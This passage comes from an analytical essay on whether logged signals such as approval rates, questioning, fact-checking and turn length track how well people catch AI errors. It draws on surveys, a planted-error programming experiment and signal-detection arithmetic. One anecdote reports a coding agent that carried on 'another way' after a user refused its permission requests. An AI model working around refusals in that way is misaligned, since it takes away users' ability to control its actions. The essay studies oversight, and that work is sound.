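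The same survey gives less support to the idea that people compensate for granting agents more autonomy. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with more approval without close review. That alone could reflect a move from approving to monitoring, but the survey found no significant relationship between autonomy and safeguard use in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they may differ from what logs would show.

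### Human involvement on simple and complex tasks

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude judged that a human was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

The gap can appear even when people don't neglect complex work. Someone who approves every step of a five-step task is involved in all five tool calls, while someone who carefully reviews the result of a 500-step task may be involved in only one. Anthropic offers this as one explanation and also suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence.

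Anthropic treats both percentages as upper bounds because, in a manual check, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none but was nearly always right when it found no involvement. For example, an agent that moderates messages processes text that people wrote, although nobody is steering the agent. The true gap could be smaller or larger than 20 points. If the true figures were 80% and 65%, the gap would be 15 points, and if they were 85% and 50%, it would be 35.

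Neither figure includes checks that a customer's staff make afterwards. But a person can also be involved in a task without checking anything, so even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of the catch rate.

### Time worked without interruption

A log also shows how long an agent works before it stops. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Baumann and colleagues found a similarly skewed distribution, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

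Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, whereas better capabilities alone would probably have caused jumps. It suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's possible explanations include the doubling of the user base and a return from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. Either could shorten turns without anyone supervising more closely.

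Turn length is also a poor proxy for oversight because it depends on the agent's speed. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times faster. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, this mode would cut it to 18 minutes with no change in the user's attention. Several agents working in parallel would also shorten the turn. As with a gap in a chat, the log doesn't show whether the user was paying attention.

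Long turns may still matter for oversight because an early mistake can affect more of the work before anyone has to look at it. Counting the consequential actions the agent takes between human decisions would measure this better than counting minutes.

### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026. The August post put the figure at 97%. Anthropic interprets these rates as signs of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Chance is unlikely to explain a change of that size in such a widely used product.

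To read the change as a decline in attention, several things would have to be equal in both periods:

- **The prompts:** both figures would need to cover the same types of action, such as shell commands and file edits.
- **The settings:** users would need to have exempted the same actions from prompts.
- **The users and tasks:** experience, type of work and the consequences of a mistake would need to be similar.
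- **The agent:** it would need to make questionable requests equally often.
- **The counting:** both figures would need to treat cancelled and unanswered prompts in the same way.

Neither post gives enough detail to check all of these, and some of them changed. A growing number of users had rules allowing shell commands. Such a rule lowered the approval rate in the earlier example because it removed prompts that the user always approved. Auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts, also became available in March. If the users most inclined to approve prompts without reading them switched to it, the remaining users should have rejected prompts more often. Both changes would probably have lowered the approval rate, so they are unlikely to explain the rise. Fewer questionable requests from the model or less attentive users could explain it.

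### What a high approval rate can hide

An approval rate cannot distinguish safe requests from inattentive users, even if it stays constant. If *p* is the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

rejection rate = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Consider two people who each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. One reads every request, while the other rejects 3% at random:

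| | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% |
| Rejects at random | about 1 of 30 | about 29 of 970 | 97% |

The approval rate limits how many dangerous requests a user can have caught. If 6% of requests were dangerous, a user who rejected only 3% of requests could have caught at most half of the dangerous ones. But the log doesn't show how many requests were dangerous. Anthropic says that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands, so even careful users would probably have a high approval rate.

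Surveys provide better evidence that people approve some requests without reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate how careful they are. In interviews, some described clicking through familiar prompts or approving requests because they were in a rush. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure and shouldn't count as evidence of a stable preference.

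But people who pay little attention to most prompts may still check the dangerous ones. In the same survey, 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who approves routine file reads without looking but studies every deletion could have an approval rate of 99% and still catch most serious errors. Providers should therefore publish approval rates by type of action. A rise from 93% to 97% for deletions would be much more worrying than the same rise for commands that list files.

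Developers check an agent's work by reviewing its code as well as by approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who pays little attention to approval prompts may therefore still review the code carefully. But code review can't undo a deletion or a leaked password, so it doesn't fully replace careful approval.

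Rejections are ambiguous too. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. Counting rejections would mean recording each of these refusals as a successful intervention.

### Why people reject plans more often

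Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to the August post, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This comparison is more informative than the approval rate alone because it shows that users do refuse when asked for a different kind of decision. The difference fits Anthropic's view that people click through permission prompts out of habit.

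A higher rejection rate for plans than for individual commands doesn't prove that users review plans more critically, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject it over any one of them. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual commands and is equally critical of each step in a plan. If a plan has 16 independent steps, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows how much of the gap could come from plans containing more decisions.

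A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design or have thought of a new requirement, whereas a permission prompt usually covers one step in work they have already requested. People who ask for plans may have larger or less clearly defined tasks. A fairer test would compare how often the same users object to the same risky action in a plan and in a permission prompt.

Anthropic published the August figures to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The figures may be accurate, but Anthropic's case is stronger if users are inattentive, and the post doesn't break down approval rates by type of action, which would help test whether they are. The same post describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers encountered a planted dangerous command, which tests attention far more directly than an approval rate does. The 93% and 97% measurements will be difficult to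 repeat because auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August, so people have far fewer prompts to answer.

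## Whether visible checking predicts caught errors

A provider can use a count of questions or interruptions to track oversight only if the count rises and falls with the catch rate over time and otherwise stays roughly the same. Showing that people who question more also catch more is weaker evidence, because it compares different people at one moment. The provider whose questioning rate fell from 20% to 14% needs to compare one year with the next. Over a year, a new model or a redesigned product can change everyone's behaviour at once, and comparing careful users with careless ones wouldn't show how that affects the count.

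### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters to patients because they are quicker or cheaper to obtain. For example, heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats had already responded to treatment. By the 1991 report, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

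Irregular beats predicted death across patients, but suppressing the beats with these drugs made death more likely. The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter standard in 1989, under which a surrogate is valid only if a test of a treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the real outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) later distinguished association across patients from association across trials, which measures whether treatments that change the surrogate more also change the outcome more.

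For oversight, the counterpart of a trial is a change that affects many users, such as a new model, a redesigned approval prompt or another year of routine use. An analyst would have to measure the catch rate independently before and after several such changes and check whether the questioning rate moved with it. A single comparison can only rule out the questioning rate as a proxy for the catch rate.

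A pattern found across people can even reverse within one person. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes in their programming experiment. Across all the tasks with a silent error, participants' gaze came to rest less often when they fixed the error (147 times a minute) than when they missed it (167). But for the 16 participants who fixed one silent error and missed another, gaze came to rest about seven times a minute *more* often on the task where they fixed the error. This within-person difference became uncertain after adjusting for time on task and other factors. Still, an employer who had learned from the pooled data that people oversee better when their gaze comes to rest less often could have misread a change in an individual employee.

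### From a check to a fix

The programming experiment allows a direct comparison of checking with catching, because the researchers planted the errors and knew which tasks contained one. They traced how far people got on each of the 71 tasks with a silent error:

| Step reached | All tasks (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
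| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the error | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the error | 26 | 9 | 17 |

People fixed two more errors, one in each round, without going through all these steps, which brings the total to 28.

The largest drop was between tasks where people did any check and tasks where they did a relevant one. Of the 43 missed errors, 29 never received a check aimed at a specific risk. In five more tasks, people tested a plausible risk unrelated to the error, and in four they recognised the error but failed to fix it. The other five were the cases where people produced evidence of the error but misread it.

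One task shows how specific a useful check can be. The agent had to merge overlapping class times in each room, but its code also merged back-to-back classes. To expose the error, a participant had to enter two classes where one began at the exact minute the other ended. Only one of 12 people fixed it. Testing that one case would have revealed more than testing several ordinary timetables.

Doing any extra check predicts success when all the tasks are pooled. People fixed 28 of the 65 errors where they did more than the compulsory check, and none of the six where they did only that check, though six tasks are very few. But counting checks would not have revealed the change between rounds, when the catch rate nearly doubled while the count stayed flat.

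However, the count could have risen by eight points at most, because people made extra checks on 91.7% of tasks in the first round. It might still have shown a decline if they had stopped checking altogether. The questioning and fact-checking rates in chat logs are far lower, so they have much more room to move in both directions.

Counting only targeted checks, meaning those aimed at a specific risk, would work better. People fixed 26 of the 40 errors where they made a targeted check (65%) and 2 of the other 31 (6%). The share of tasks with a targeted check also rose between rounds, from 50.0% to 62.9%. But this 13-point rise was about half the 24-point rise in errors fixed, and was small enough to be due to chance. People improved more clearly at recognising errors. When they had evidence of the error in front of them, they recognised the error in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19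 of 20 in the second.

That step would be hard to measure from deployment logs. An analyst might train a classifier to distinguish "check this" from a request to test refunds, but the two coders who labelled participants' messages and test code agreed on only 75% of the sample they both coded. Dissanayake and colleagues knew what the error was because they had planted it, whereas an analyst working from logs would have to identify the error before judging whether a test exposed it.

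### How much the experiment can show

The two rounds show only one change in the catch rate, and that change was unusual. One participant said that seeing their first-round results had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Participants may also have improved through practice. Someone who becomes less attentive over months of routine work could change differently, perhaps by skipping checks altogether, and a simple count of checks would then predict caught errors better than it did in this study.

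The experiment was also small, with short tasks and a controlled agent, so it doesn't show how people check a large codebase or the work of a current agent. These limits matter less for the narrower finding that the number of checks can stay flat while the catch rate changes, because one clear case is enough to establish it.

The experiment also included obvious errors, which failed the compulsory check and had a comment pointing to the problem. Participants readily identified these, but catching one did little to keep them alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that immediately followed an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, many logged corrections to crashes and failed tests would be poor evidence that the same users notice silent errors.

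### Time and confidence

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups, unlike the typing pauses mentioned earlier. Time on task is a tempting proxy because it is easy to get from a log.

Some of the extra time must come from catching the error, because a person who finds a bug then has to fix it and test the new code. Time was also a poor guide to the catch rate across tasks. The billing task, where the agent's code ignored refunds, took people 6.1 minutes on average, and 75% of them fixed the error. The timetable task took 8.7 minutes on average, and 8% fixed the error. If a provider's customers moved from work like the billing task to work like the timetable task, time per task would rise while the catch rate fell sharply.

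Asking users how confident they are wouldn't help much either. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the first round was 4.30 after participants fixed an error and 4.12 after they missed one. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants had seen their first-round results before the second round, but there was no evidence that their confidence had become a better guide to whether they had missed an error.

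Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. But among the 16 who fixed one silent error and missed the other, the rating was on average 0.93 points higher for the task where they succeeded. They gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough. A provider that surveys its users should still compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, because an average across a changing group of users could easily hide the pattern.

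### Fluent users and invisible failures

The main evidence that questioning and iteration in chats go with noticing errors comes from *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). The paper sampled about 27,000 real English-language conversations from WildChat, spread evenly over 27 months. A language model graded how skilfully each user worked with the AI, from "minimal" to "high" fluency, based on behaviours such as refining a request over several turns or passively accepting the AI's output. Other models then judged whether the AI had failed and whether the user had reacted.

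The main analysis covers 20,969 of these conversations and excludes two large groups of unusual ones. A failure is visible if the user noticed and reacted to it, and invisible if the user did neither. In the remaining failures, called mixed, the user reacted to one problem and missed another.

| | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
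| Failures that were invisible | 22.1% | 85.6% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that fluent users run into more failures because they attempt harder tasks, but notice more of them because they engage critically with the answers. If they are right, the behaviours the Fluency Index counts would be useful signs of oversight.

The comparison looks less favourable to fluent users when the mixed cases are included. They reacted to a much larger share of failures, but their conversations were slightly more likely to contain a problem they did not react to. Such problems appeared in about 41% of their failed conversations and 26% of all their conversations, compared with 88% and 21% for users with minimal fluency. The share of all conversations, like the total number of missed errors, depends on how often the AI fails as well as on how good people are at noticing.

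A more serious problem is that the same messages determine both the fluency grade and the failure label. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) lists explicit corrections, pointed requests for clarification and repeated requests among the signs of a visible failure. A user who does these things also looks fluent, because pushing back and refining raise the fluency grade.

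This overlap could produce a strong correlation even if all users were equally good at noticing errors. Suppose 100 conversations each contain an error, and users object in 30 of them at random. If objecting leads to a high fluency grade, the 30 users who objected will be graded as fluent and have only visible failures, while the other 70 will be graded as less fluent and have only invisible ones. The correlation in this example would be even stronger than the one in the real table.

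Potts and Sudhof also fitted a statistical model that controlled for conversation length, task complexity and the number of fluent behaviours. Fluency still predicted whether a failure was visible. These controls address the concern that the result only reflects fluent users having longer conversations. They can't remove an overlap in the definitions, because a correction from the user would still make it more likely that the user is labelled fluent and that the failure is labelled visible.

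Single-message conversations make the overlap worse. In an earlier sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, 63% had only one user message, so the user had no opportunity to react to the answer. Across the sample, 79% of failures were invisible, compared with 50% in conversations with more than one user message. Potts and Sudhof also replaced the old answers in 2,000 single-message conversations with answers from newer models, and found that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this result can't show whether people notice newer models' errors.

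The failure labels are fairly uncertain. Two models agreed on the type of failure in 94% of cases, but both read the same short report on each conversation. When they read the conversations directly, they agreed in 86% of cases. On the more basic question of whether an answer contained a factual error, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

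A fairer test would separate the two measurements. Reviewers could identify errors in the AI's answers without seeing how the user replied. The analyst could then measure how much each user questioned the AI in earlier conversations and check whether this predicted who caught the errors in later ones. This would still only compare users with one another, but the method of measurement would no longer guarantee a correlation.

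The programming experiment also gives some reason to doubt that skill with AI is enough to catch errors. People with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent errors, but people who rated themselves more proficient in Python were better. A user may know to ask why the AI chose a method and still be unable to judge whether the answer is good.

### Checks that happen outside the chat

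Users can also catch errors without telling the AI. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) used an AI interviewer to ask 129 people who had registered for a course on using AI about their recent work with Claude. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's output against something external, such as a source document, their own data, a colleague or another AI. In ten accounts, the person used a second AI to check the first one's work.

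Participants most often named lack of subject knowledge as a barrier, ahead of time pressure, which Anthropic had expected to come first. This fits the finding about Python proficiency. It also means that users may check elsewhere because they cannot judge the answer themselves. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's recommendations, and a chat log would not show this.

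Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About two thirds (67.3%) agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 10.5% disagreed. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content and 51.6% chose numbers. Trust in the chatbot had no detectable relationship with double-checking, so users who come to trust an assistant more may still verify its output.

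These percentages are much higher than the rates in chat logs. In the Fluency Index, users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations and questioned the AI's reasoning in 15.8%. The interviews and the survey count people, while the Fluency Index counts conversations, so the difference doesn't measure how much checking the logs miss. If 100 people each had ten conversations a week and checked the answer in one of them, all 100 could truthfully say they check, but only 10% of conversations would include a check.

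The samples differ too. Anthropic interviewed motivated volunteers, only 94 of whom finished, and doesn't claim the percentages apply to users in general. Most of Pyae's respondents were students, and many worked in computing or engineering. People in both groups may have exaggerated how careful they are. In the survey, "double-check" could also include asking the chatbot itself, which would appear in a log. The two sources are good evidence that people check outside the chat, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

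A fixed amount of hidden checking wouldn't spoil a trend. The danger is that the share of checking that takes place in the chat changes. The earlier formula for rejected requests also works for chat answers, with *p* as the share that contain a consequential error, if it includes *v*, the share of objections that users voice in the chat instead of dealing with them elsewhere. If *v* is the same for right and wrong answers, then

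visible objections per answer = *v* × [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

Suppose 10% of answers contain an error, the catch rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and users voice half their objections. The log would then contain 7.5 objections per 100 answers. If the catch rate fell to 40%, the count would drop to 6.5. If users instead kept catching 60% of errors but voiced only 40% of their objections, it would drop to 6.0. A modest shift toward dealing with errors outside the logged conversation could therefore lower the count more than a one-third drop in the errors users catch.

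Changes of this kind are quite likely. When Pyae asked what would make people more confident in a chatbot's answers without double-checking, the most common request was for sources. If a provider linked to sources beside each claim, users could open them without typing anything, and requests for sources would fall. Some people in Anthropic's interviews responded to a missed error by requiring Claude to quote its source text before making a recommendation. A user who does this has become more careful but has less reason to ask for a source later.

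### A month of questioning and agreeing

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people over a month and measured both their behaviour in conversation with a chatbot and their accuracy without AI. In three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed these items with the chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged new items alone.

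Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item with the chatbot than before. But when they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The decline was almost entirely in spotting fakes. They did not become clearly worse at recognising real items, so their ability to tell the two apart seems to have fallen. A change in their threshold for objecting would not explain this. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the chatbot, was 6.8 points lower by the end of the month, but that difference could be due to chance.

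To measure conversational behaviour, Rani and colleagues searched the participants' messages for words and phrases that suggest questioning or agreement. The paper is inconsistent about the results. The most complete figures are in its main analysis, which also reports significance tests:

| | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants questioning the AI | 12.8% | 17.7% | 15.6% |
| Participants agreeing with the AI | 20.9% | not given | 28.5% |

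A figure caption instead gives 23.0% as the starting value for agreement and describes questioning as declining. In the discussion section, questioning rises from 15.6% to 19.9% in the early weeks. Agreement increases in every version, but the direction of the change in questioning differs between parts of the paper.

In the table, the rate of questioning was slightly higher at the end of the month than at the start, although only the rise between the start and week 2 was statistically significant. A provider using this rate as a proxy for unaided accuracy would have missed the 15-point decline in accuracy. The rise in agreement would have been a better warning.

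But both measures are doubtful because the word lists were very broad. The questioning list included "who", "what" and "how", so it would pick up a participant who asked who runs the World Economic Forum, even though that participant was curious about the topic and wasn't disputing anything. The agreement list included "yes" and "sure", so answering yes to one of the chatbot's own questions could count as agreement. "Are you sure" was on the questioning list, even though it contains "sure", which was on the agreement list.

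The chatbot was also expected to be right nearly always, because the researchers had tested it beforehand and removed the six items out of 55 that it misclassified. Agreeing with it more often was therefore reasonable, and questioning it would have caught few errors. The study measured how well people could spot fake news alone, which is related to catching an AI's errors but isn't the same skill. It also had no comparison group that did the tasks without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the decline. The result suggests that how much people question an AI can be a poor guide to their independent judgement, but it doesn't show how closely questioning follows the catch rate when the AI makes mistakes.

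### Judging questioning, fact-checking and iteration

Questioning the AI's reasoning is the most defensible proxy, because a user who disputes a wrong answer has often caught an error, so a large fall in questioning is worth investigating. But Potts and Sudhof's correlation is at least partly built in, and in the misinformation study, questioning did not clearly fall when accuracy did. The provider whose rate dropped from 20% to 14% has reason to test its users' catch rate directly, but it can't conclude that the catch rate fell. It would learn more by separating specific objections from general ones such as "are you sure?", because targeted checks were much more closely related to success in the programming experiment.

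The rate of fact-checking in chat logs is probably a worse guide to trends, even though fact-checking sounds closer to what a provider wants to measure. Users often check facts outside the conversation, and those who find that the answer was right have no reason to report back. New features, such as links to sources, can make checking easier while reducing how much of it appears in the logs. The rate might still be useful in a product where users have no other way to look up a source, or for an employer that can combine the chat log with records of what its staff looked up.

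Iteration shouldn't be used as a proxy for oversight. In the Fluency Index's artifact conversations, it moved in the opposite direction from scrutiny, and its overall rate of 85.7% leaves it little room to rise. In Pyae's survey, how often people asked a chatbot to improve its answers had a correlation of 0.48 with their satisfaction, compared with 0.21 for double-checking. One of the 12 regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their main experiment described paying little attention during long exchanges and mostly replying "yes", "no" or that something hadn't worked and needed fixing. A classifier could easily label such a conversation as iterative, even though the user had barely looked at the AI's output.

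## How better models and lower stakes change the need to check

If a model makes fewer mistakes, users have fewer to object to. A provider whose users object less often therefore needs to know how much of the fall a better model could explain by itself. The formula used earlier for rejected permission requests gives the answer. If users voice every objection where the log records it,

visible intervention rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

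### How a better model affects the count

Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%. At first users stay as good at catching errors as before, and then their catch rate collapses:

| | Old model | New model, same oversight | New model, worse oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Visible interventions | 10.5% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
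| Uncaught errors | 4.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The count falls by 4.4 percentage points when oversight hasn't changed, but by only 0.8 points when users lose two thirds of their ability to catch errors. Anyone watching the count would probably worry more about the first case, even though oversight got worse only in the second.

The count barely changes after the collapse because the effect of a change in the catch rate is proportional to the error rate. A 40-point fall in the catch rate lowers the count by four points if 10% of outputs are wrong, but by only 0.8 points if 2% are. Most interventions with the new model are false alarms, so a small change in the false-alarm rate can move the count by just as much. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5.0% to 5.8% as the catch rate collapsed, the count would stay the same. If it instead fell to 4.2% and the catch rate stayed at 60%, the count would be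 5.3%, the same as after the collapse, even though users had improved.

Uncaught errors are still less common with the new model after the collapse in oversight (1.6% of outputs) than they were with the old model (4.0%). However, the drop would have been a third larger if oversight had not worsened.

The same arithmetic applies to the provider whose questioning rate fell from 20% to 14%. If each conversation counts as one output, the 20% rate could have come from a model that was wrong 20% of the time and users with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In that case, either a fall in the error rate to 8% or a fall in the catch rate to 30% would explain the whole drop. The better model would cut uncaught errors from 8% of conversations to 3.2%, while the worse oversight would raise them to 14%.

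### When a check is worth its cost

These examples treat the catch rate as independent of the error rate, but a sensible user would check less as the model improved. A check pays for itself when

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the check finds it > cost of checking

The loss is whatever the user saves by catching the error now instead of dealing with it later.

Suppose an assistant turns meeting notes into a list of tasks. A mistake in the list wastes 30 minutes. Comparing the list with the notes takes two minutes and finds 60% of mistakes. If 20% of lists contain a mistake, the check saves an average of 0.20 × 30 × 0.6 = 3.6 minutes, so it is worth doing. If a better model makes mistakes in only 5% of lists, the check saves an average of 0.9 minutes, which is less than the two minutes it takes, so it is no longer worth doing. Lower stakes have the same effect. If a mistake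 by the old model wasted only ten minutes, the check would save an average of 1.2 minutes, which is also less than it takes.

A rare but severe error can reverse this. Suppose the assistant also prepares payments, and one in 1,000 has a wrong account number that takes 100 hours to sort out. A two-minute check that finds 60% of these errors saves an average of 3.6 minutes per payment (0.001 × 6,000 × 0.6), so the user should check every payment.

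Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this reasoning from whether to check to how long to check. In one of the paper's examples, a worker who looks for an error takes five minutes on average to find it, an uncaught error costs 600 minutes, and repairing a caught one costs ten. The worker should keep looking until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. Checking isn't worthwhile at all if the error rate is below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time is

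5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%) minutes

At an error rate of 10%, the worker should check for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of errors. At 2%, the worker should check for about four minutes and will catch 58%. In both cases, 0.85% of outputs go out with an uncaught error. The exact figures depend on simplifying assumptions about how people search for errors, but a large fall in the catch rate can be the right response to a better model. Even a directly measured catch rate should therefore be interpreted alongside the error rate.

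### Why people may misjudge the need to check

Users rarely know the chance of error. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption, assumes that people may know an AI's benchmark scores but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. Misjudging the error rate wastes time. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra uncaught errors are counted. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes.

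Users also learn the error rate by checking, a benefit the simple rule leaves out. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, a worker would need to audit 352 outputs and find no errors. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm an agent's steps, suggests that as agents improve, checking becomes less useful for catching frequent errors and more useful for keeping trust accurate.

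Rare errors may also be harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, argues that highly accurate output can become harder to verify because inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern among people labelling images. In one of its studies, when only 10% of images contained the target, combining more people's judgements increased the miss rate.

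People who miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer haven't necessarily become worse at spotting them. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for objecting depends on the odds that an output is correct. When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, those odds rise from 9:1 to 49:1, so a reviewer should require stronger evidence before objecting. If the user in the table used the best threshold for each model, with the same sensitivity and the same costs for misses and false alarms, their catch rate would fall from 60% on the old model to 26% on the new one, and visible interventions would fall from 10.5% to 1.1%.

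Under the same rule, a check can also be worthwhile for an employer but not for the employee who makes it. If the employee bears only a tenth of the 30-minute loss from a bad task list, the two-minute check isn't worth it for them, even with the old model. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that workers can rationally cut checking in ways that harm their institution, without misjudging the AI. It also shows that small differences in checking ability can switch a worker from checking AI output to accepting it unchecked. A log could therefore record a sudden drop in checking after only a slight change in circumstances.

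Paying people for accuracy becomes a less effective way to keep them checking as models improve. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. If the AI makes half as many errors, checking improves the worker's accuracy by half as much, so a bonus for each correct output would have to double to keep the same incentive.

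### Whether real users adjust

People's own accounts of when they check roughly match the rule. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Some said they skipped checks on unimportant tasks or had come to trust AI over time, while others said they checked work they would have to answer for. But 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would not help them catch an error that looked plausible.

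There is less behavioural evidence, especially on stakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI answers and found none that varied the type of content. Those experiments therefore did not test whether users check high-stakes answers more than low-stakes ones.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested how people respond when an AI becomes less accurate. They asked 917 people a total of 8,253 questions about videos on three topics, such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Each person was given short or long videos, and had no AI, a helpful AI or a deceptive one. The deceptive AI answered normally for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. With short videos, its accuracy fell from 97% to 8%.

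Some participants responded to the deceptive AI by checking its answers. In the third round with short videos, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9% of questions if the AI was helpful and 15.7% if it was deceptive. With long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. But most of those who relied on the AI alone continued to do so. With short videos, people in the deceptive condition asked the AI without opening the video for 42.8% of questions in the second round and 39.7% in the third.

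Reliance also grew when the AI wasn't improving. With the helpful AI and short videos, the share of questions that people answered using the AI alone rose from 22.4% in the first round to 42.3% in the third, while the AI's accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. Tiredness is unlikely to explain much of this, because people without AI watched the relevant part of the video almost as often in the last round (78.0%) as in the first (79.4%). The people with AI may have sensibly learned that it was usually right, or they may have got used to not checking.

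Participants had only three questions with the deceptive AI in which to notice the change, and they had little to lose from a wrong answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people would react at work over several months. It is better evidence that users can miss a huge change in accuracy when the wrong answers are plausible. A chat log would not have recorded the extra checking, because people did it by watching a video.

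In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that checking depended more on the person than on whether the answer was right. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Eighty-two people consulted at least one website other than an AI tool on every question, while 63 never consulted one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit such sites, but whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no detectable difference.

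Participants did consult these sites more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, so they seem to have tried to check where errors were likely. But their judgement was poor. When the chatbot was right, those who thought the question was hard for it were more likely to reject its answer.

Yazan and colleagues describe trust as a prior attitude, but they measured it after the task, so the experience of checking may have influenced it. Because all participants saw the same proportion of wrong answers, the study can't show whether people check less when a model's overall error rate falls. It does suggest that a provider could release a much better model and see little change in checking among users who always or never check.

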